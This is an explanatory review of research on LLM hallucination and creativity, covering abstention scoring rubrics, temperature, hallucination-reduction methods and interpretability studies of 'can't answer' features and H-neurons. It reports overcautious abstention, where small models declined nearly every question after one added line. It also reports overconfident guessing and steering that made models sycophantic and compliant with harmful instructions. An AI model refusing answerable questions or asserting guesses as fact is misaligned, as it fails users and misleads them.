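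Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering and medical entrance exams have used them, as did the American SAT in earlier years. Researchers had also tried them in hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to this practice: write the rule into the question, and do so in the benchmarks that developers already care about. A test with such an open rubric might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

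The Nature version of the paper uses a different scale with the same threshold. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. With t at 0.75, a model with 60% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and gets 0.75 if it abstains, so it should again abstain.

Stating the rule matters because developers who don't know the penalty have to choose between a cautious model, which will score best if the penalty is high, and a bold one, which will score best if it is low. When the prompt gives the threshold, one model can adapt to it and do best at every setting. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It doesn't require the model to state a probability, and an examiner can check for it by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

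Open rubrics therefore remove one apparent trade-off, between answering more questions and making fewer errors. A developer with a single fixed policy must choose between the two, but a model that follows the stated threshold can answer more questions for one user and abstain more often for another.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues added an experiment that tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to their code, the test covered all 4,326 questions and used several instructions about abstaining.

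One part of the experiment tested a simple consistency check for reducing hallucination, which compares two answers to the same question. A model that has learned a birthday should give the same date twice, but one that is guessing will often give different dates, so abstaining is safer when the answers disagree.

When no scoring rule was stated, the check lowered accuracy, in one case from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the check had made the model worse and would leave it out. But under open rubrics, the check brought gains. A fall from 0.71 to 0.61 means 10 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, which loses 10 points if each correct answer earns one. If the rubric deducts 3 points per error, preventing four errors saves 12 points and more than makes up for that loss.

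The second finding concerns how well the models followed the stated rules. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose. But Moon notes that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, every one of them scored below a program that always abstains. On the Nature article's scale, a model's lead over that program is

(share of questions answered) × (accuracy on those questions − t)

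A negative result means the model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer at the first threshold, and fewer than 90% at the second. The models were overconfident and answered too many questions.

The consistency check is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. The experiment is weaker evidence that binary grading caused the models' overconfidence, because nobody trained two otherwise identical models under different grading rules and compared them.

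### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In other tests, models responded much less to stated penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is about 99% sure. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 per question. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that has rewarded any answer over no answer.

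*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' estimates of their own uncertainty affect their decisions. In its test, RiskEval, models either answer or abstain, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The test can also have them state their confidence. The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

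Wang and colleagues then used software to keep each model's answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that their own decisions about whether to answer had not reflected.

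That information was far from accurate, though. All ten models still scored below zero with the software's help. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence on these questions averaged 89%, and it differed from the model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. The models failed partly because they answered despite low confidence and partly because they were overconfident.

The four models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the threshold, so the effect may depend on the type of question or the wording of the instruction. Moon tested the wording on smaller models whose weights anyone can download. The main experiment used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each version answered the same 500 factual questions with no scoring rule and with the Nature article's rule at three thresholds. Moon then repeated the test with an added instruction to reply only with the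 answer or "I abstain".

| Average share of questions on which the models abstained | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while raising the threshold had almost none. Without the line, raising the threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence in the answer stayed the same. In the worst case, a model did this on 40% of the questions.

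Moon also told the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. Given a probability of 0.8, a model should offer the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" option available, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about 3 percentage points.

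These models reached a 91% abstention rate partly by abstaining on many questions they could have answered. To show this, Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, adjusted the result using questions with known answers, and had software apply the threshold. At t = 0.5, the software let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7%. The software was less reliable on unfamiliar material. When Moon adjusted it on one set of questions and applied it to another, it scored worse at t = 0.75 than the models did with the "I abstain" line.

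Moon's models are much smaller than the ones in the Nature article, and possibly no large commercial model behaves this way. The result still exposes a weakness in open rubrics as a test, because a developer could raise a model's abstention rate, and sometimes its score, without training it to distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Moon recommends that evaluations also report whether abstention follows the threshold and which questions the model answers.

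### Objections to open rubrics

Users seldom state a threshold, but the proposal by Kalai and colleagues also allows it to go in the system message, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user types a question. A legal research service could set it at 90% for all its users if a false precedent would do nine times as much harm as a real one would do good. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but this varies with the problem, the product and the user, so benchmark designers would find it hard to agree on one. Stating a threshold still makes the grading fair, even if the number is arbitrary.

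This reply works well for a product with one purpose. A general chatbot has to work out from each request how much an error would matter. In a December 2025 talk on the work, Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala said the target could change with the context. But models that follow a stated threshold poorly are unlikely to do better with one they have to infer.

Another objection is that the three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" leave out much of what a careful person would say. Someone who isn't sure of a birthday might answer "some time in autumn", leave out the doubtful detail or ask which person the question means. The scheme also treats a date one day off the same as a date six months off, and a single false sentence would make a long biography count as wrong.

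Kalai and colleagues acknowledge all this and call their own scheme "a false trichotomy". They argue that three categories are better than two because the third at least lets a model admit ignorance. This argument is fair for short factual questions but much weaker for a legal brief, where the most useful response might cite two cases with confidence and flag a third for the lawyer to check.

Changing the tests may also not change how models are trained. If rewards for correct answers and ratings from people both favour guessing, a new scoring rule on a leaderboard won't remove either incentive. Developers would also have to change the rewards, as Mohamadi and colleagues, among others, have tried to do. Leaderboards also don't seem to fully determine what developers build. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its small models, the newer one abstains far more often than o4-mini and is slightly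 less accurate.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to adopt methods that already reduce hallucinations while those methods lower the scores that customers and competitors see. A better scoring rule on the main benchmarks would remove that disincentive, though they don't claim that it would eliminate hallucinations by itself. RiskEval, from January 2026, puts explicit penalties in its prompts and draws its questions from established benchmarks, but it is still the kind of separate test that Kalai and colleagues consider insufficient. Their proposal requires the main benchmarks to change their own headline scores.

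### What the grading argument leaves open about creativity

Right-or-wrong grading helps explain why later training fails to remove false content, but not where that content comes from, because pretrained models produce it before anyone has graded them. This explanation doesn't involve creativity. Binary grading rewards guessing a letter on a multiple-choice test just as it rewards inventing a birthday, so it would also reward guessing by a program that couldn't write fiction.

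This counts against the forced trade-off. If a model cites *Marlow v. Pennick Ferries* in a brief partly because training rewarded any answer over none, that part of the error isn't a necessary result of being able to write the scene for a novelist. The threshold rule doesn't apply to the novelist's request, because no single courtroom scene is correct and so there is no probability of being right to compare with t. A developer could penalise false precedents and leave fiction out of the grading scheme.

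Such training might still affect how models write fiction, but these experiments can't show whether it would. SimpleQA contains only factual questions, and nobody measured the four models' creative work before and after the scoring changed. Wang and colleagues warn that confidence and abstention may work differently in creative writing, where users may disagree about what counts as an error, but they did not test this.

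In Moon's results, one added line made small models decline nearly everything, including questions they could have answered. If training to abstain had a similarly broad effect, a model might refuse the novelist's request as well as the lawyer's, or write only the safest scene it could.

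## Experiments that change how a fixed model generates text

Some experiments avoid the possible side effects of training by leaving a model's weights alone and changing only the procedure that turns its predictions into text. The simplest change is to the temperature, which many people treat as a model's creativity setting.

### What temperature does

Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

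P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidates. A low temperature widens the gaps between probabilities and a high one narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

Suppose a user asks for a planet with rings, and the model gives "Saturn" a score of 2, "Mars" 1 and "Neptune" 0. Saturn and Neptune have rings, but Mars doesn't. If we ignore all other words, the probabilities (rounded) are:

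| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn (right, obvious) | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| Mars (wrong) | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| Neptune (right, less obvious) | 2% | 9% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves the chance of the wrong answer but cuts the chance of Neptune by more than four-fifths. Raising the temperature makes both more likely. The formula uses only the scores, so it treats a word that is unlikely because it is false the same as one that is unlikely because few people would think of it.

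Mohsin and colleagues describe the same limitation in terms of uncertainty. A model can be uncertain because it lacks the facts or because a question has many good answers, and a fixed temperature does not adapt to the difference. Their trade-off between low and high temperatures appears in the planet example, but other methods could do better. For example, deleting Mars and leaving the other scores unchanged would remove the error and raise Neptune from 9% to 12%.

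### Errors and correct answers that rise together

The most direct experimental support for a trade-off comes from *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025). They tested four of Meta's Llama models, with 1 to 13 billion weights, on 600 trivia questions and 256 questions that people typed into Google. Every question had at least three correct answers. Each model answered each question 50 times, at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0.

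He and colleagues measured hallucination as the share of answers that were wrong, and creativity as the number of different correct answers after software had grouped those with nearly the same meaning. Both measures rose with the temperature, and the researchers concluded that creativity always comes with hallucination.

The planet example would produce the same pattern. At a temperature of 0.6, 15% of answers are wrong, and 50 answers include an average of 1.77 different correct ones. At 1.0, 24% are wrong and the average is 1.99. A program that drew at random from a list of three words would get these results, so the pattern doesn't require anything like creativity.

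The measure also leaves out most of what people mean by creativity. An answer counts only if it matches one already on the list of correct answers, so the score counts the known facts a model produces. The courtroom scene that a novelist wanted from *Marlow v. Pennick Ferries* could never earn a point. He et al. acknowledge that their definition is narrow and doesn't fully cover originality in open-ended tasks. The models are also old, with two from 2023 and two from 2024.

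A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can stop at an early layer and read an answer from there. In a second part of the experiment, He and colleagues scored each layer, giving equal weight to creativity and accuracy. The last layer often wasn't the best. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, for example, layer 8 had the best balance on both sets of questions. This suggests that the balance depends on the layer as well as on the temperature, although a layer can get a high combined score by gaining more variety than it loses in accuracy.

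### Temperature and creative writing

Stories give a better test of creativity than trivia. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave the largest Llama 2 chat model the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales. A story's novelty was how much it differed from the one the model wrote when it always chose the most likely token.

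Each increase of 1 in temperature raised the novelty rating by about 0.3 points and made the stories about 0.24 points harder to follow. Across the full temperature range, novelty therefore rose by only about 0.6 points. Temperature had no detectable effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences fitted together. Peeperkorn and colleagues also compared 100 stories at each temperature by computer. High temperatures produced variety sooner but didn't lead to very different kinds of story. The experiment was small and used one prompt, but it gives little support to the idea that temperature controls creativity.

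*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of OLMo-7B with the model's training data, which its developers had published. The study measured originality as the share of short word sequences in the output that never appeared in the training data, and used GPT-4o to rate quality. The tasks were finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, originality kept rising. A combined score for originality and quality rose at first and then fell, because quality eventually collapsed.

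Further training, by contrast, raised both quality and novelty on all three tasks. On the poetry task, the original OLMo-7B scored 0.39 for quality, and 41% of its five-word sequences were absent from the training data. The version that its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 0.62, and 71% of its sequences were absent. Padmakumar and colleagues had only one such pair of models, and their quality score doesn't measure factual accuracy. Still, the comparison shows that a trade-off produced by one setting can disappear when developers change the model in another way.

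Higher temperature doesn't even reliably increase novelty. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) asked a range of models for ten words as different from each other as possible, a standard test of divergent thinking in people. As the temperature rose, scores went up in some model families and down in others. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary database outscored every model family at every temperature. The researchers concluded that the test can't distinguish creativity from randomness, a problem for any measure that rewards variety alone.

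### Temperature and factual errors

In *HalluHard* (2026), changing the temperature had little effect on the hallucination rates of two models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The models had to cite sources in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Outside programming, a claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1. On legal questions alone, it was 44.8% at 0 and 46.1% at 1. GLM-4.7's rate stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% at all three temperatures tested.

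This result probably differs from He and colleagues' because the questions were different. On an easy trivia question, the likeliest answer is often right, so extra randomness adds errors. When a lawyer asks for an obscure precedent, the likeliest continuation may already be an invented case like *Marlow*, so removing the randomness doesn't help.

*HalluHard* also contradicts He and colleagues' finding that larger models make more errors. GPT-5 hallucinated less than the smaller GPT-5-mini, which hallucinated less than the still smaller GPT-5-nano. Users of some recent models can hardly use temperature as a control, because OpenAI doesn't let them change it in the GPT-5 models tested and Google advises leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0.

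Temperature does affect accuracy on other tests, but how much depends heavily on the model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered the accuracy of six of thirteen models by 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The other seven lost at most 10 points.

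Sometimes a model needs randomness to get the right answer at all. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, gave four models problems in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically collected 1,500 answers to each problem at each of at least 16 temperatures. Nearly all the problems followed one of two patterns:

- The model is right at a temperature of 0, and its success rate falls as the temperature rises.
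- The model is wrong at a temperature of 0. Its success rate rises from zero to a peak at some higher temperature and then falls.

In the second pattern, the correct solution is one of the less likely ones, so the model never produces it at a cautious setting. Randomness then helps if there is a way to recognise a correct solution, such as a set of tests for a computer program. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A developer can therefore let the model make many bad attempts and give the user only the rare good one. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on how many attempts are allowed.

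### Three methods that target hallucination

Temperature changes all the probabilities at once, so a better test of the forced trade-off would use methods designed to remove falsehoods. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods, all at a temperature of 1.0. They expected all three to reduce creativity.

The first method, chain of verification, makes a model check its own draft:

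1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in that answer.
3. It answers those questions and uses the results to recommend changes.
4. It writes a final version.

In the lawyer's case, the draft might cite *Marlow*, and one of the questions might be which court decided it. If the model can't answer, it can drop the case from the final brief. The method can fail because the model has no outside source to consult and might invent a court as easily as it invented the case.

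The second method, decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa), uses the fact that software can read a prediction from any layer. For each token, it finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer, and then scores each candidate x as

log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

Here q_N(x) is the probability the last layer gives to x, and q_M(x) is the probability the earlier layer gives to it. The idea is that factual knowledge tends to emerge in later layers, so a word whose probability rises between the two layers is more likely to be right.

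Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. An early layer gives "Sydney" 40% and "Canberra" 10%, and the last layer gives "Sydney" 40% and "Canberra" 50%. Canberra's probability has grown fivefold and Sydney's hasn't changed, so after the subtraction the odds are five to one for Canberra, or about 83% to 17%. The method also discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability in the last layer. The cutoff here would be 5%, so "Melbourne" would be discarded if it had 4%.

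The third method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use a real document instead of relying on what is stored in its weights. For a legal brief, the collection might be a database of judgments.

### What the methods did to creativity

Banerjee and colleagues tested five models on NeoCoder, a set of 199 programming problems. Each problem comes with about 30 human solutions and up to five constraints that forbid particular techniques. The convergent score is the share of a model's programs that pass all the tests and avoid the forbidden techniques. The divergent score is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the human solutions, averaged over the model's programs. A program that uses five techniques, two of them new, scores 0.4.

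Three of the models were also tested on CS4, a story-writing test with 50 instructions and between 7 and 39 constraints on each story. GPT-4 writes a basic story, and the model under test revises it to meet the constraints. The convergent score multiplies the story's coherence by the share of constraints it satisfies. The divergent score measures how rarely the story repeats its own wording, by multiplying the shares of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique. For example, shares of 90%, 95% and 98% give a score of about 0.84.

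Banerjee and colleagues ran every test three times and averaged the results. These are the approximate changes in divergent creativity, relative to the same model without the method:

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | Llama 1B: up to +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B: +2% to +4%; Mistral 7B: −3% to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B: +5% to +8%; Mistral 7B: +2% |
| Layer contrast | Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen-Coder 7B: −1% to −0.5%; Llama 1B: −2.5% to −1%; Mistral 7B: mostly down to −2.5%, with one rise to +3% | Llama 1B: down to −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral 7B: −3% to −2% |
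| Retrieval | between −5% and +3%, depending on the model | not tested |

These percentages are relative, so a gain of 12.5% would take a score from 0.40 to 0.45. None of the methods changed convergent creativity much, and the small changes had no consistent direction.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that verification helps because the questions make a model consider alternatives instead of keeping its first idea. They think retrieval did little because the passages were often irrelevant. The programming problems are set in short stories, while the document collection was mostly tutorials, technical documentation and code. They didn't measure how relevant the passages were, so this explanation is a guess. They didn't try retrieval on the story test because an invented story has no obvious collection of documents to search.

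### Why contrasting layers reduced variety

To find out why DoLa reduced divergent creativity, Banerjee and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a NeoCoder solution would be divergently creative. The researchers used only convergently creative solutions, so that the probes wouldn't just learn to separate working programs from broken ones.

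Probes on the early layers predicted creativity better than probes on the later ones. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's predictions, so it may remove some of the activity that leads to unusual solutions.

The researchers then tried to reverse the effect. They kept the usual subtraction but added the predictions of the five layers most closely linked to creativity and subtracted those of the five least closely linked. Divergent creativity rose in the Llama and Qwen-Coder models, and convergent creativity did not fall. This suggests that contrasting layers doesn't have to reduce variety, though it does under DoLa.

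That evidence has several weaknesses. The NeoCoder gain was measured against ordinary DoLa, which had already lowered the scores, so part of the gain may only have reversed that loss. The story result comes from one model. The researchers had too few good solutions to train the probes on, so they added some that the models had written with the hallucination-reduction methods switched on. The probes might therefore have learned partly to recognise the method that produced a solution. Probes trained on one model's solutions worked poorly on another's, so each model needs its own probes.

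The loss of variety could also come from DoLa's cutoff, which removes the least likely words at every step, whereas the unmodified models could choose any word. The cutoff could reduce variety even if early layers had nothing to do with creativity. An experiment that applied the cutoff without the subtraction would separate the two explanations.

*CreativityNeuro* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that creativity and accuracy separate so cleanly. It adjusts a model's weights to improve divergent thinking, and the experiments suggested that the weights involved in divergent thinking can't be separated from those involved in factual reasoning. The paper does not establish whether this is a basic feature of such models or a side effect of the technique used to identify the important weights. Whole layers and large groups of weights are also coarser targets than, for instance, the circuits that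 recognise known names.

### Whether the results refute the forced trade-off

Chain of verification raised most of the creativity scores, while DoLa lowered most of them, so the effect on creativity depends on the method. This is some evidence against the claim that reducing hallucination always reduces creativity, but it doesn't refute it, because Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure hallucination on either test. They relied on the methods' reputation for reducing it elsewhere.

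It is also unclear what would count as less hallucination on these tests. A story has few facts to get wrong, since the task allows most of what it invents. A programming solution can contain a hallucination, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, but the convergent score doesn't distinguish this from an ordinary bug.

The divergent scores are weak measures of creativity. On the story test, a string of random words would score close to the maximum because it would rarely repeat a phrase. Shorter stories also have fewer chances to repeat a phrase, so a method can change the score just by changing the length of the story. On NeoCoder, the divergent score doesn't require a program to work, so a broken program full of strange techniques can score higher than a correct and elegant one. The convergent scores stayed steady, which is some evidence that the models didn't become more varied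 by writing nonsense.

Another problem is that the effects are small. Most of the NeoCoder losses under DoLa were 1% or less, while retrieval produced changes of up to 5% that Banerjee and colleagues treat as no effect. The gains from verification are larger and appear on both tests, so they are harder to attribute to chance. But verification also gives a model a second attempt at its answer. The researchers didn't compare it with simply asking the model to revise, which might have produced the same gains without any fact-checking.

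There seems to be no published replication, and all the models in the experiment date from 2023 or 2024. The closest evidence for newer models is about retrieval. In *HalluHard*, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2's, with reasoning on, from 53.8% to 38.2%. If retrieval also leaves creativity roughly unchanged in these models, as it did in the older ones, that would be a counterexample to the forced trade-off. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for legal briefs and courtroom scenes, with search on and off, and having readers judge the scenes without knowing whether search was on.

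## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

Researchers can't tell from a model's output whether the same components invented *Marlow v. Pennick Ferries* for the lawyer and for the novelist. They have to change the activity inside the model and see which kinds of text it can still produce. So far they have mostly studied short factual questions, many about named people. Their results suggest that one mechanism produces a plausible answer and a partly separate one determines whether the model gives it. If so, engineers might be able to adjust the second without changing the first.

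### How researchers isolate a feature

A language model does much of its calculation in simple units called neurons. Even a small model such as Google's Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 of them. A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated tasks, so switching it off reveals little. Researchers look instead for features, patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name.

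One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token. Each d is the fixed pattern of one feature, each a is the strength of that feature at this token, and b is a constant. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages where it is active.

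To test the label, they change the feature's strength while the model is running:

x_new = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If strengthening a feature labelled "unfamiliar name" makes the model reply that it doesn't recognise someone, that is evidence that the label is accurate.

Labels based only on examples can mislead. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. Depending on the model and the data, 45% to 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with them into text without reasoning.

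### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate what a model knows from what it doesn't. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Each feature then received a score for detecting unknown items:

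(share of unknown items on which it is active) − (share of known items on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 90% of the unknown items and 5% of the known ones would score 0.85. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of item. One was active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a Beatles song that doesn't exist. Its counterpart for known items was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

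The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown items to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Without any intervention, it declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-item feature, it declined almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could activate that feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-item feature made it decline only slightly less often, though in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

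Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the features also influenced whether the chat model declined to answer. Later training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to declining.

Strengthening the unknown-item feature would be a poor cure for hallucination, because it also made the model decline a question about a well-known player. Besides blocking answers, the feature interferes with recall. When a model recalls a fact, components called attention heads carry information from the name to the end of the question. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, so detecting unfamiliar names and recalling facts aren't fully separate processes.

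### A default tendency to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features in place of its neurons, mapped how the features influenced one another, and tested the results by intervening in the original model.

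One test used the name Michael Batkin, which the model didn't recognise. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he played, it generated an apology for not finding a definite record of him. In the chat, features related to sport still promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly.

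The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, because features that respond to all kinds of chat prompts switch them on. An unfamiliar name activates them further. The model can answer a question about Michael Jordan because his name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones.

The model can give a false answer when this suppression happens by mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in his field that other people wrote. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's had, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the answer. The model declined to answer when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

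Lindsey and colleagues could reverse each of these responses, at least some of the time:

| Request | Usual response | Change to the "known answer" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | declines | strengthened | names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | weakened | sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | declines | strengthened | hallucinates |
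| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | names a paper he didn't write | weakened substantially | eventually declines |

Other interventions gave unexpected results; for example, strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded they had found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter.

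### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from false answers instead of unfamiliar names. They asked six models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few neurons as possible.

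The neurons it selected, which Gao and colleagues call H-neurons, made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, that is about 35 neurons. On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about invented things was 43%, worse than with random neurons.

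Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying them generally made the models more compliant, though not with every increase in the factor. The models more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, and repeated false information from the prompt. They also gave up correct answers more readily when a user expressed doubt, and followed more harmful instructions. The researchers argue that hallucination is one form of a general tendency to give users what they ask for. If so, the H-neurons help determine whether a model goes along with a request, but they are not the source of what it invents.

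A later test raises doubts about how specific these neurons are. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using three sets of questions. Small groups of neurons again predicted false answers. But of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 were closely correlated with unselected neurons, and none was selected for all three question sets. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, any of which the classifier might have picked.

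Switching off the selected neurons also didn't make the model more accurate. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall had nothing to do with the selected neurons' link to hallucination. The rest is hard to interpret because the scoring program counted explicit refusals as wrong. The model may have declined some questions instead of guessing, or the intervention may have damaged it. Cavus and colleagues did not test the model's other abilities.

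Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), whose title suggests the same difficulty, steered seven models along directions that distinguish factual from fabricated content and measured whether their output became factual. Steering can make a model decline to answer, but if the model never learned Michael Batkin's sport, no change to its activity will supply it.

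### How far a separate gate explains hallucination

The Batkin prompts are the best evidence for a gate, a mechanism that determines whether the model asserts an answer. The model was ready to name a sport with or without the chat formatting, and the "can't answer" features determined whether it did. On this account, false precedents depend on the gate opening when it should stay closed, and a more accurate gate could stop them without the forced trade-off.

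This explanation works less well for *Marlow*. Batkin's name was in the question, so the model could recognise it as unfamiliar before writing anything. A lawyer who asks for a precedent on lost luggage gives the model no case name to check, and the name first appears in the answer, after the model has begun to supply a case. The question about Karpathy's paper is a closer match because the model had to produce a title that wasn't in the question, but his familiar name led the model to answer. None of these experiments traced how a model invents a case, or an explanation several paragraphs long, from a request that names nobody.

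Ferrando and colleagues warn that their features may be specific to recalling facts. Gao and colleagues found that the same neurons also affected responses to false premises and harmful requests, but they tested their classifiers only on questions with short answers. The evidence for a gate is therefore strongest for questions about named things and weak for the longer texts in which false precedents usually appear.

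A stronger gate might also interfere with fiction. If the "can't answer" features are active by default in every chat, they are presumably active when a novelist asks for a scene, and nobody has established what suppresses them there. The novelist's prompt may also contain many unfamiliar names and false premises, such as the nonexistent Pennick Ferries and 1987 judgment. If the model treats these as it should in a legal brief, it might point out that the company doesn't exist instead of writing the scene. Suppressing the H-neurons carries a similar risk, because a novelist needs the model to accept an invented premise.

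### Interventions and creative work

No published study appears to have closed such a gate and then measured a model's stories or ideas. The closest experiment, *CreativityNeuro*, instead strengthened creativity and measured factual accuracy. It identified weights that mattered for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", and increased them in six models. Human raters found the models' ideas more original but less useful. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

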